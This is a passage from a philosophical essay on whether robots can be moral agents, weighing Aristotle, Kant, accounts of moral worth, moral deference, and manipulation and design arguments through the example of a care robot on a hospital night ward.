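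Another objection, from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is that Sullins's view needlessly complicates the question of who is to blame. Sullins concedes much of this. He says the caregiver that meets all three requirements would be "quite a machine", and nobody was offering one when he wrote. He recommends treating lesser machines the way people treat guard dogs, with most of the praise or blame going to those who decided to own and use the animal.

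The weakest step, though, is the inference from the role to whoever fills it. A nurse's role includes tasks, such as giving medicine and sitting with frightened patients, but it also includes answering for how they are done. She can explain herself to a relative, report her own mistake, or tell her supervisor that his order is a bad one. A robot could do all the tasks on the night ward without answering for any of them. The hospital would then need a person to do that, and should probably name that person on the rota.

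## Whether the act was done for the right reason

Two nurses each sit with a frightened patient. One stays because her patient is afraid, the other because she has heard that an inspector will visit the ward tonight. Both patients have company, and a supervisor who looked in would have no complaint about either nurse. Yet most people who knew the nurses' reasons would think better of the one who stayed for her patient's sake. Philosophers have tried to explain this difference since antiquity, and their explanations become relevant to robots when we ask why a robot stayed with a patient.

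### Aristotle's grammarian

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes doing just acts from being just. He holds that people become just by doing just acts, as they learn the lyre by playing it. This raises a puzzle, because someone who does just acts already seems to be just. Aristotle answers that a person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or at someone else's suggestion, but is a grammarian only if he draws on his own knowledge of grammar. A child, for example, can repeat a correct Latin sentence after her teacher without knowing any Latin.

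Virtue demands more than grammar does. A well-made sentence or chair is good because of its own features, whatever its maker had in mind. A just act can have all the right features although the person who does it does not do it justly. To act as a just person acts, Aristotle says, an agent must meet three conditions:

1. He must have knowledge.
2. He must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake.
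3. The act must come from a firm and unchangeable character.

Aristotle adds that knowledge alone matters little here and that the other two conditions are all-important. The nurse waiting for the inspector knows what she is doing, but she isn't doing it for its own sake.

Like the child with the Latin sentence, the nurse under orders acts at another's prompting. Aristotle doesn't hold this against anyone, because it is how people begin. A trainee sits with patients because her tutor sends her, and after some years she may go without being sent. A robot that obeys an order starts in the same way, but it is less clear that it can progress beyond obeying orders.

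### Kant's shopkeeper

In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant distinguishes between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty. He gives the example of a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because overcharging would be bad for business. Kant holds that this conduct conforms to duty but has no moral worth.

The naturally sympathetic man is a harder case because he is neither vain nor self-interested and enjoys making other people happy. Kant says his kindness deserves "praise and encouragement, but not esteem". Kant then imagines the same man so overwhelmed by grief that other people's troubles no longer touch him. If the man still helps them because it is his duty, his action has, in Kant's view, genuine moral worth for the first time.

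Velleman says that one of the most puzzling ideas in Kant's book is that doing one's duty unwillingly has a special value. In a well-known objection, Michael Stocker (1976) describes a patient who is touched that a friend has come to see him in hospital, until the friend explains that he came out of duty. The patient on the night ward would probably also prefer a nurse who helps him because she is sorry for him to one who helps him out of duty.

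Kant's defenders reply that he may have chosen the grieving man because the man's motive is easy to see, not because sympathy deprives an act of moral worth. Kant does write that obstacles make a good will stand out by contrast. On this reading, a nurse who pities her patient could also be acting from duty. Kant's wording partly counts against it, since he also says that an action done from duty must wholly exclude the influence of inclination.

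A better reply is that when sympathy alone leads someone to do the right thing, it is partly by luck, because sympathy doesn't depend on whether helping is right. In Barbara Herman's example, a sympathetic passer-by sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum late at night, and helps. He would feel the same sympathy whether the person was a porter or a thief, and only an interest in whether helping was right would have led him to ask which.

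A robot resembles Kant's example of the man who helps without feeling anything, but that man understands that he has a duty and overcomes his indifference to do it. A robot built to stay has no indifference to overcome. Its programming is more like an inclination, a tendency that it happens to have and that its makers have directed at the public good. Kant would deny the robot's act moral worth in any case, because he thinks that only a rational being can act on its idea of a law.

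### Two accounts of moral worth

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, separates how desirable an action is from how much credit the agent deserves for it. Two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommends it. Although their gifts do equal good, the two donors don't deserve equal praise. Arpaly notes that even John Stuart Mill, who judged acts by their results, thought motives matter when we judge people.

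Philosophers disagree about which motives earn credit. Tal and Tierney (2023) describe two views in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*. Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold what we can call the reasons view, that an agent deserves credit if she does the right thing because of the features that make it right. On the rightness view, she must do it because it is right. A nurse who stays with a patient because he is frightened and alone deserves credit on the reasons view, even if she never thinks the words "right" or "wrong".

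Nearly everyone in both camps agrees that an agent earns no credit for doing right by accident, but even an agent who always does right can do so by accident in this sense. Arpaly imagines a world in which some invisible hand ensures that the profit motive always leads to right actions. The shopkeeper in that world reliably charges fair prices but gets no credit, because he does it for profit and not for fairness. He is like a reader who picks up *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a fine novel. Engineers can more plausibly promise that a machine will be reliable than anything else about it, but on this argument reliability is not enough for moral worth.

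Arpaly has two main examples against the rightness view. Ron wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish, as he is, and he believes killing is wrong only when the victim is a Jew. He sincerely wants to do right, and refraining is right, yet he deserves no praise for it. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes this is stealing and therefore wrong. When he gets the chance to turn Jim in, he can't do it, and he decides he must be a bad boy. If he is merely squeamish, Arpaly says, he has done something good by accident. But on her reading, he has spent weeks talking to Jim and has come to see him as a person like himself, without putting it into words. If so, he is responding to what makes helping Jim right, and he deserves praise.

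Ron's case is not a serious problem for more recent versions of the rightness view. In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Paulina Sliwa requires both a concern for doing what is right and knowledge that the act is right. Ron has a true belief about killing Tamara, but he holds it on such bad grounds that it isn't knowledge. Huck's case remains a problem, because he has neither the knowledge nor the concern. Someone who finds him plainly admirable will lean towards the reasons view.

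Defenders of the rightness view, among whom Cunningham lists Zoë Johnson King, can make the same charge of accident against the reasons view. Huck means to help Jim, but he doesn't do the right thing on purpose, since he thinks he is doing wrong. It seems lucky that the concern he acted on was a good one. Coates (2021), in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, replies on behalf of the reasons view that such acts no longer look accidental once we take into account conditional reasons, which count only if some further condition holds.

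Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, doubts that either camp can keep all the claims it wants to make. Kantians claim that praiseworthy acts are never accidental and also that an act's worth does not depend on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. But calling an act non-accidental already implies something about what the agent would have done in other circumstances. This makes it hard to judge a nurse only by what she does tonight, but it helps anyone testing a machine, since a tester can observe what the machine does in many other circumstances.

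Credit also comes in degrees. Arpaly compares a woman who would go on helping people even while severely depressed, one who stops when her own troubles mount, and one who donates on a whim because her credit card is within reach of the bed. All three act for moral reasons, but some care more than others. Arpaly suggests three rough signs of how much someone cares: what she feels, what she notices, and how much it takes to stop her.

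### What the two accounts imply for a machine

The accounts of moral worth agree about some of the night ward's carers and divide over others.

| Why the carer stays | Credit on the reasons view | Credit on the rightness view |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse: the patient is afraid, and she gives no thought to right and wrong | Yes | No |
| Nurse: she knows that it is right and wants to do right, but his fear leaves her cold | Doubtful | Yes |
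| Nurse: an inspector is coming | No | No |
| Robot: it received a command | No | No |
| Robot: its rule is "if a patient is distressed, stay" | Depends on whether it acts for a reason at all | No |

A robot that stays with a frightened patient only because it was commanded to is clearly not acting for the right reason. It would stay beside an empty bed if given the same command, so the patient's fear is not why it stays.

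Fear makes staying right, and it also triggers the robot's distress rule. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits 2010) requires that the reasons that move an agent coincide with the reasons that justify the act, and the robot seems to meet this requirement. But Arpaly gives Huck no credit on the version of his story in which a primitive mechanism moves him, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, because he then isn't acting for a reason. A routine that starts when a microphone picks up crying seems closer to that mechanism than to Huck's response to Jim after weeks together on the raft.

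Arpaly also thinks moral concern is a form of desire. A robot could show two of the three signs of it. It could notice distress that a tired nurse would miss, and it could resist distractions. But a programmer could double its resistance to distraction by changing one number, and it would be strange if this made the robot twice as praiseworthy.

On the rightness view, the rule is not enough, because nothing in the robot represents staying as right. Engineers can add something of the sort. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a computer science paper that shares Markovits's title, describes a machine that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Before the machine chooses, a filter removes morally impermissible options, using default rules that link a morally relevant fact to a type of action. In the paper's example, one rule favours waiting in front of a bridge, another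 favours rescuing somebody who is drowning, and the rescue takes priority if the two conflict. A "moral judge" accuses the machine when it violates an obligation, and the machine's rules change in response.

According to the paper, it is intuitively convincing that such a machine has good reasons for its moral decisions. The machine does have them in one useful sense, since an inspector could read off why it left the bridge and went to the river. But the part that chooses still selects actions for reward, and the filter only limits its options. Kant's shopkeeper would be in much the same position if an official crossed out every unfair price before he could charge it.

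Utilitarianism produces an odd result here. If total happiness makes acts right, then Formosa and Ryan's driverless car, which counts pedestrians and swerves towards the smaller number, responds to the right feature, while a nurse who thinks only of the patient in front of her does not. Markovits accepts that her account has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, and counts this against utilitarianism.

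### Taking someone's word for it

The nurse under orders may have stayed for fear of a reprimand, in which case she acted from self-interest, like the shopkeeper. Or she may have been unsure whether to stay and trusted her supervisor's judgement that she should, as people do with what Vallini calls guidance orders. Philosophers call this moral deference, which means holding a moral belief, or acting on one, only because someone else says it is right.

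*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) quotes a case from Alison Hills in which Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a normally reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Many philosophers feel that there is something wrong with this, although nobody would mind if she had taken the friend's word for a train time. These "pessimists" don't object to children learning morality from their parents, or to adults taking advice and then thinking about it.

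Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks moral understanding, a grasp of how moral reasons connect to moral conclusions. She may accept that eating meat is wrong and fail to see that this covers chicken. Hills breaks understanding down into six abilities. A nurse who understands why she should stay can usually:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is right;
- explain it in her own words;
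- conclude that she should stay from the fact that the patient is frightened and alone;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a frightened patient whose daughter is with him;
- supply the reason if she knows only that staying is right;
- supply the reason in the similar case too.

These are things an agent does, so the list doesn't exclude machines. The robot with the distress rule has the third ability and perhaps no other. A language model can produce explanations and deal with variations on a case, but its explanations, like some of those people give, may have little to do with what led it to act.

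Robert Howell tests the idea with an imaginary app called Google Morals, which gives the correct answer to any moral question. Users who follow its advice always do the right thing, but Howell thinks they still fall short. A user who looks up whether to order the steak may learn that she shouldn't, without this affecting how she feels about cattle or what she notices on a farm, so the belief isn't part of her character. Andreas Mogensen similarly objects that people who rely on moral testimony do not guide their lives by values that express who they are. Sarah McGrath raises a more practical worry, that it is very hard to tell whose moral judgement is better than one's own. This worry doesn't apply to Google Morals, because Howell stipulates that its answers are correct.

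Sliwa argues that moral testimony is no more problematic than testimony about anything else. People regularly ask one another for moral advice, and often they should. An exhausted nurse who suspects that her dislike of a patient is affecting her judgement does well to ask a colleague whether to stay. On Sliwa's account of moral worth, she can deserve full credit for staying, because a reliable colleague can pass on the knowledge that it is right. She deserves less credit on the reasons view, since she may not know what makes it right. Huck had the reasons without the knowledge, so he deserves more credit on the reasons view than on Sliwa's.

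Aristotle quotes Hesiod as saying that the best man works things out for himself, but that a man who listens to good advice is also good. This seems about right. A person can earn credit for deferring well, because she chooses whom to ask and stops listening if the advice turns cruel, but a robot that obeys whoever has logged in does neither of these things.

### Whether rules can capture morality

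A robot that follows moral rules can only be as good as the rules. Aristotle thought that particular cases fall under no art or precept, and that people must consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser (2015) use this idea to argue against moral machines. They define codifiability as the claim that universal rules could capture the true moral theory, and that someone with no moral education could apply these rules competently in any situation. If the claim is false, an agent needs moral judgement to respond properly to moral reasons. They argue that computers can't make moral judgements. Gudmunsen supports this by citing Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote that computers' behaviour must be "either arbitrary or strictly rulelike".

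The night ward example makes the premise about rules plausible. "Stay with frightened patients until they are calm" is a good rule except when the patient is frightened of the robot or wants to cry alone, or when someone in the next room stops breathing. A programmer can add an exception for each case, but those exceptions have exceptions too, and "unless it would be unkind" helps only someone who already knows what is unkind.

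The premise about computers is weaker, because it uses "rule" in a different sense from the premise about morality. Purves and colleagues call morality codifiable if a morally uneducated person could apply its rules. A trained neural network follows rules in the sense that it multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed way. But nobody could use those billions of numbers as a guide to conduct, and they don't contain a moral theory that anyone has written down. So a machine can follow strict rules in its arithmetic without relying on codified morality. Brain cells may also follow strict laws, but that doesn't mean a nurse makes judgements by applying codified rules. The argument is strong against machines whose makers write out the moral rules, but much weaker against machines that learn from examples.

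Purves and colleagues give a second argument, which holds even if morality can be codified. They imagine a racist who wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When an army drawn largely from that group invades his country, he enlists, obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. Most of us would be uneasy about sending him, although he does nothing that a soldier with better motives wouldn't do. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon should trouble us in a related way, because it cannot act for the right reasons either. The comparison is imperfect, because the weapon may act for no reason at all, which is less disturbing than acting for a vile one.

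### The Moral Decision Machine

Gudmunsen proposes a counterexample to the view that machines cannot respond to moral reasons. In the example, computer scientists in the distant future collect a vast database of moral decisions from hundreds of years of human history. Each entry is a "snapshot" of the facts surrounding one decision, including the context, the relationships between the people and the role of the person who acted. The Moral Decision Machine uses sensors, internet searches and its memory to gather the same kinds of facts about its own situation. It then finds a snapshot that is identical in every relevant respect and does exactly what the human did.

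Gudmunsen first argues that this machine responds adequately to moral reasons. Two situations with the same relevant facts contain the same moral reasons. The human in the snapshot responded to those reasons, and the machine detects the same facts and acts in the same way, so it responds to them as well as people do. It needs neither emotions nor an evolutionary history, and nobody has had to codify moral principles.

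He illustrates this with a hostage negotiation. There is one hostage, the building has three entrances, it is two in the morning and the media are watching. The machine finds a past siege that matches and repeats what the negotiator did then, including the explanations he gave. If the hostage-taker reacts differently from the one in the past siege, the machine looks for a new snapshot.

Gudmunsen considers several objections. One is that the machine may be cautious for an hour and then reckless, because its second snapshot features a bolder negotiator. He replies that most negotiators would respond to roughly the same reasons. Another is that the machine will repeat human blunders, but he points out that ordinary people blunder and are still moral agents. A third is that the judgement isn't the machine's own. He answers that people use calculators, and that the database is as much a part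 of the machine as a brain is of a person. The last is that no two situations are identical. He answers that they need to match only where it matters, so a driver on his phone, for instance, may count as a distracted driver.

The snapshots are a bigger problem than Gudmunsen allows, because they record what people did and the facts around them but not why they did it. Suppose the best match for tonight's ward is the nurse who stayed to impress the inspector. Gudmunsen says that the machine acts for the same reasons as the human, which would mean that it too is trying to impress an inspector. He could say instead that it responds to the patient's fear, whatever the nurse's motive was. This is partly true, since a calm patient would have produced a different match. The machine therefore meets the standard of behaving differently when the reasons differ. But by Arpaly's standard it looks like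 the shopkeeper in the world of the invisible hand, since it dependably does the right thing but does it because of the match.

The search also requires much moral judgement, because someone has to decide which differences between situations matter. Gudmunsen wants the margin of error to be tight enough that most people agree it captures the relevant moral differences. If the designers can state in advance what is relevant in every case, they have codified a good deal of morality after all, and if they can't, the machine will sometimes copy the wrong person. He could fairly reply that the machine might learn what counts as similar, as the image recognition systems he mentions do. But the moral judgement would then come from the learned sense of similarity, and the database would be little more than its training material.

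Gudmunsen also claims that the machine is still not a moral agent, because it defers to the human, treating whatever the human did as decisive evidence of what is right, regardless of anything else it knows. He points out that one can defer to a gesture or a demonstration as well as to a statement, so the machine can defer to the human even though the human never meant to give advice.

Gudmunsen thinks it is reasonable for the machine to defer to humans, because it is "morally blind" and they are experts by comparison, so it relies on them as a blind person relies on directions. He also thinks the machine has understanding, since it responds adequately to moral reasons. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier admission that it might be unable to express, identify or understand those reasons, and Hills would surely say that it lacks understanding. The remaining objection to deference, which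 Howell and Mogensen make, is that the machine does not act on values of its own and so is not autonomous in the philosophical sense. Gudmunsen argues that if deference really does undermine autonomy, the machine lacks the control over its actions that responsibility requires, and without responsibility it is not a moral agent.

As it stands, the argument would also rule out people who are moral agents. Eleanor defers, but she is still responsible for what she eats. If a nurse leaves a terrified patient because a colleague told her it was fine, we blame the nurse as well as the colleague. Deference may reduce the credit a person deserves, but it doesn't normally make her incapable of deserving credit.

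Eleanor, unlike the machine, could have chosen not to defer. She decided to trust her friend, and she would presumably stop if the friend began recommending cannibalism. A blind person who follows directions can likewise ask somebody else. The machine has no view of its own that could lead it to doubt a snapshot. Gudmunsen's conclusion is therefore plausible for this machine, but only because the machine can do nothing except defer.

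This matters when he extends the argument to real systems. He thinks that machines under direct control and machines that learn from a supervisor's feedback both defer, and that systems that work from human text or data are a borderline case. He even suggests that all artificial systems defer to their designers, though he treats design as a separate problem. But if learning from a supervisor's feedback ruled out autonomy, no adult would be autonomous, because children learn that way too. A better test for a trained machine is whether it can come to reject some of what its trainers taught it, for a good reason rather than through a fault.

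### Whether a robot can be virtuous

Aristotle's conditions are stricter than any account of a single act's worth, because they also concern the kind of agent that performs it. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, conclude that no existing machine comes close to meeting them. They say that people call a cash machine honest in the way children call a favourite doll good, when the machine is merely reliable. They argue that we can distinguish a person who gives to the poor out of kindness from one who does so for publicity, but can't draw this distinction for a machine that is unable to depart from its algorithm, even if the algorithm expresses ethical rules.

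Their more distinctive argument is that a machine's designers choose its goal, even if the machine works out the means. They contrast ethics with chess, a comparison that defenders of moral machines like to use. The goal of winning at chess is external to the player and covers only the game, whereas the goal in ethics is to be a good person, which nobody can separate from the agent or confine to one part of life. A robot that only comforts patients, however well, is at best good at comforting. Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp (2022), who also draw on Aristotle in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, likewise deny that robots can be virtuous, though robots may behave as if they were.

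The point about departing from an algorithm is the less convincing part of this case. Aristotle's virtuous person has a firm and unchangeable character, and we don't think less of a kind nurse because she couldn't bring herself to mock a dying man. On firmness alone, a robot that never tires or loses its temper might do better than she does. But Arpaly argues that steadiness is only evidence of character. A teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years seems devoted to his students, until we learn that he would have been just as punctual managing child workers in an unsafe fireworks factory. Similarly, a hospital robot that would guard a torture cell as reliably as it sits by a patient's bed is steady without being devoted to anyone.

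Some researchers are more hopeful about machines that acquire their habits. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) proposes a framework for artificial moral cognition that draws on virtue theory. Aristotle remarked that nobody can train a stone to move upwards, even by throwing it into the air ten thousand times. Unlike the stone, a robot that learns from feedback can be trained, rather like a person who becomes brave by repeatedly facing danger.

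Yet Aristotle expected training to change what a person enjoys. To be temperate, a person must be glad to resist a pleasure, rather than resent having to. A reward signal in a computer is a number, and whether a machine could be glad of anything depends on whether it can have experiences. The hospital can more easily find out whether the robot's habits last when the incentives change. If managers began to reward the robot for leaving frightened patients, and it was still learning from reward, it would learn to leave them. A trainee nurse might go along with such a policy too, but a nurse with the settled character Aristotle describes would argue with the managers or look for another job.

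## Whether being designed by someone else rules out moral agency

If a ward robot would learn to abandon patients when its managers rewarded it for leaving, it seems to have no values except those other people give it. A robot with excellent habits raises the same worry. It stays with frightened patients because its makers wanted it to, so perhaps the makers, rather than the robot, acted well, and the robot is equipment they used.

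### The programming objection

The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord illustrated this objection with a laboratory robot called PERI, as Simon (2020) recounts in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*. PERI holds a ball that represents the Earth. Keeping hold of the ball stands for a good act, and dropping it stands for a bad one. PERI's program determines which it does, so its programmers made the choice. If the program instead rolled dice and PERI dropped the ball, the programmers might be surprised, but PERI still wouldn't have chosen to drop it.

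Sullins also uses his point about upbringing against Bringsjord, arguing that if being shaped by others disqualifies PERI from moral agency, it disqualifies everybody. The nurse who decides to stay with her patient did not choose her genes or her parents, and both may have contributed a great deal to her kindness.

Simon answers that nobody selects a child's genes one by one, whereas programmers determine everything a robot can do. The claim about robots is out of date, because engineers who train a neural network do not write its behaviour line by line and often cannot predict it. The claim about children still strengthens the objection, because it shows that although outside influences make everyone what they are, most people were not designed by another person. Courtenage (2023) argues similarly in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that machines may choose their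 actions but are excused because their designers fix in advance the beliefs and desires from which they choose.

### Johnson's landmine

In *Computer systems*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson (2006) starts from a standard account of action with five conditions. The agent must have a mental state that includes beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent's body must move, and the mental state must cause the movement. The movement must have an effect in the world, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computers can meet all but the first condition, because they cannot form intentions, which come from an agent's freedom.

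Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, who both believe Mary is about to do something terrible. Both want to stop her and have a gun within reach, but only John shoots. Because the men share these beliefs and desires, Johnson attributes the difference to John's free decision. Some people think neural networks might be free in a similar way, since their behaviour is not always predictable. Johnson replies that we have no way of knowing whether any such freedom resembles ours. That is a reason to suspend judgement, but she concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents.

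Johnson's account of what computers do have is more persuasive. Designers build an artefact to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, and users then put it somewhere for a purpose. Suppose soldiers bury a landmine during a war, and years later a child steps on it and dies. Neither the soldiers nor the designers meant to kill this child. But the explosion differs from a rockfall, because human intentions explain why the field contained something that explodes under pressure. Johnson says that the designer, artefact and user acted together.

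Johnson extends the point to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns which techniques work best on which machines. After a while, its designer may not know how it does this. She argues that this makes no difference, because "even when it learns, it learns as it was programmed to learn", and a designer who can't foresee the results has simply taken a risk.

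When the ward robot comforts a patient, it does so partly because its designers cared about frightened people and the hospital decided to put it on the ward. The designers and the hospital may deserve some thanks, but it doesn't follow that the robot deserves none. A nurse's conduct also reflects other people's intentions, such as those of whoever wrote the ward's procedures, and she is still an agent. Johnson gives good reason to think that a designed machine never acts alone. But to show that it could not be one agent among several, she has to rely on its lack of mental states, which would count against it no matter who made it.

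### Tonkens and the Kantian machine

In *A Challenge for Machine Ethics* (2009), the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that building a Kantian moral agent violates Kant's ethics, so a machine that reasoned well from Kant's principles would have to disapprove of its own creation. Kant holds that we must never treat a rational being merely as a means, but a machine that was a moral agent in Kant's sense would be a rational being that engineers had made to do a job for them. It would also have to be free to bind itself to the moral law, whereas the makers of a ward robot want one that cannot do wrong.

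This is a serious problem for a company that hopes to sell Kantian robots, but it is weaker as an argument that the robots would not be moral agents. Parents who have a child only to get a farmhand treat the child badly, but the child can still grow up to be a moral agent. Tonkens's argument therefore gives us a reason not to build such machines rather than to deny that they would be agents. The point about freedom is more troublesome, because makers who remove every possibility of doing wrong may also remove the capacity to choose what is right.

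### Ann and Beth

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that the way robots came by their abilities might keep them from being moral agents, even if engineers gave them consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on their values and adopt those that reasons best support. Conceding these capacities avoids a common exchange in which critics name a capacity that machines lack and engineers reply that they will add it to the next model.

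They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase competing values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and loves it. If she reflects on her new life, she approves of it, just as Ann approves of hers.

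Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, in the philosophical sense of governing herself by her own values, and that Beth is not. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history, because the two women are now psychologically alike in every relevant respect.

Mele explains what went wrong with Beth's history by describing attitudes that an agent cannot shed. A value or preference is practically unsheddable when a person's own psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would let her get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she did not arrange this herself, Mele counts the attitude as compelled and therefore not authentically hers. A woman who trains herself for years until she can no longer bring herself to lie has an unsheddable attitude, but it isn't compelled, because she arranged it.

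The brainwashers overrode values that Beth already had, which nobody does to a newly built robot. To allow for this, Mele imagines a devil that creates an agent with unsheddable values and reasons for identifying with them. The agent has no judgement for the devil to bypass at that point, but its values are still compelled.

Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are like the devil's creature. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of bloodshed, the son begins to question what he is doing, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. His father shaped him heavily, but he could shed what his father had taught him. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could shed what its engineers put in.

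Hakli and Mäkelä also conclude that a robot that learns isn't fully responsible for actions rooted in the objective it was given. Such a robot may surprise its designers, but it needs an objective before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is the reward function, a rule that scores outcomes so that the system can learn to maximise its score. Without an objective, the robot would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Somebody else must therefore supply the objective, and the robot cannot get rid of it. It steers everything that the robot learns afterwards.

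But people need a starting point too. A newborn does not choose to want milk and company, and could hardly learn anything if it wanted nothing. Adults cannot get rid of most such wants. Gudmunsen gives the example of the taste for sugar and salt, which we evolved and did not choose. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of determination matters, and that programming is closer to brainwashing than to upbringing. Yet they accept Mele's view that something other than an agent can compel an attitude, so they can't say that programming is worse than genes simply because programmers are agents.

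A better reply would consider how far an agent's starting point determines what it later does. Hunger leaves a person free to become a mercenary or a peace activist. A robot whose only objective is to keep patients calm has no other objective that could lead it to question that one. This difference is a matter of degree, since a robot with many loosely defined objectives that could conflict and force it to choose would be closer to the soldier's son.

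### Plum and Ernie

Hakli and Mäkelä want history to count against robots without counting against people. The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that, if the universe is deterministic, the same reasoning reaches everyone. In each of his four cases, a man called Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and produce the reasoning that leads him to kill.
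2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, so that in these circumstances he is bound to decide to kill.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. Plum had an ordinary upbringing, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his decision.

Plum does not act on an irresistible urge in any of these cases, and he can usually regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Most readers excuse him in Case 1. Pereboom says that it can't matter whether the neuroscientists acted a few seconds before the murder or forty years before, so we should also excuse him in Case 2. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between Cases 2 and 3 or between Cases 3 and 4, and concludes that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world. Compatibilists, who think that people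 can be responsible even if determinism is true, have to reject some part of this argument.

Mele describes a similar case. A goddess, Diana, knows the laws of nature and the exact state of a deterministic universe. She assembles a zygote in a woman because she wants a certain event to occur thirty years later. The zygote grows up to be Ernie, a self-controlled man who thinks rationally about what to do and then does exactly what Diana planned.

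A robot is more like Ernie, or Plum in Case 2, than like Beth, because its designers had no earlier robot to override. This matters because many philosophers who excuse Beth do not excuse Ernie. John Martin Fischer holds that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 but is in Case 2, where the way of reasoning the neuroscientists gave him is his own. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* compares Fischer's position to Leibniz's theology, in which God settles everything at the start and people are still responsible for what they do. According to Gudmunsen, Mele himself thinks that compatibilists should count Ernie as free and responsible. So Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's theory against robots in a kind of case where Mele advises compatibilists not to worry about history.

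Harry Frankfurt denies that history matters even for Beth. In his view, a person is responsible for an action if he identifies with the desires that move him, however he acquired them. Frankfurt writes, "It is what we are, rather than the history of our development, that counts." On this view, a manipulator could create a free agent. Gary Watson adds that if another agent's plan takes away our freedom, so does nature, which fixes what we do just as firmly.

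Michael McKenna also accepts that manipulated agents like Plum can be responsible, which he calls taking the hard line. He runs Pereboom's argument in reverse, starting from Case 4, where it is at least an open question whether Plum is responsible. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, the question is equally open in Case 1. McKenna also has a tactical reason for taking the hard line, since whenever a compatibilist adds a condition to rule Plum out, an opponent can rewrite the story so that Plum meets it.

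The hard line is consistent but difficult to accept in Beth's case, because she had thought for years about how to live and the dean replaced the values she had reached. It is easier to accept for Ernie, who has only ever had the values he acts on. For machines, this suggests that building a robot threatens its agency less than changing it later. A hospital that replaced a robot's settled values overnight would be doing what the dean did to Beth.

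None of this supports moral agency for the robot whose only rule is to stay when a patient is distressed. Frankfurt requires an agent to have desires about its own desires. The robot has none, so it fails his test regardless of who made it.

### The causal source test

In 2017 the philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias tried to identify a problem with Diana's plan that determinism doesn't share. Tierney and Glick explain Deery and Nahmias's answer in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* before criticising it. On this account, the causal source of an event is the cause with the strongest link to it. We measure a link by asking whether changing the cause would change the outcome, which Tierney and Glick call reliability, and whether the link would survive changes in the surrounding conditions, which they call stability. An agent is responsible for an action only if its causal source lies in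 the agent's own decision-making.

Danny, for example, finds a wallet on a deserted street with $500 and the owner's identity card inside. He deliberates and decides to keep the money. Manny does exactly the same, but thirty years earlier Diana assembled the zygote he came from to make sure that he would.

| Possible source of the theft | Does changing it change the outcome? | Does the link survive rain? | Does it survive a police officer turning up? |
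|---|---|---|---|
| Danny's decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manny's decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diana's decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, because she would have planned for it |

Diana's decision predicts Manny's theft under more conditions than Manny's own decision does, so Diana is the source of the theft. Nothing in Danny's past predicts his theft in this way. Danny would not have stolen anything if his parents had never had a child, but many small changes over thirty years could have led their child to do something else. So Danny is the source of his theft, even if determinism is true.

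Tierney and Glick object that reliability and stability can identify different causes. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision determines more details of the murder, such as the method and the day. The boss's decision is more stable, since he would hire someone else if the assassin failed. The test doesn't tell us how to weigh reliability against stability. If neither man counts as the source, neither is responsible, which is absurd. If either reliability or stability is enough, both Manny and Diana are sources of Manny's theft. And if only stability counts, a pothole might be the source of a crash that a distracted driver could easily have avoided.

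The nurse under orders raises a similar problem. If her supervisor would have sent a colleague had she refused, his decision is a more stable cause of the patient's having company than hers. Yet it would be strange to conclude that she was not responsible for staying. The test does seem to identify something that bothers us about Diana, but one person can very reliably cause another's action without replacing that person as the one responsible for it.

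Few real designers have anything like Diana's control. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, argue that even a fully deterministic universe need not be perfectly predictable. An engineer who trains a robot without being sure how it will behave is a much weaker candidate than Diana for the source of its actions.

### Gudmunsen's exception for evolved machines

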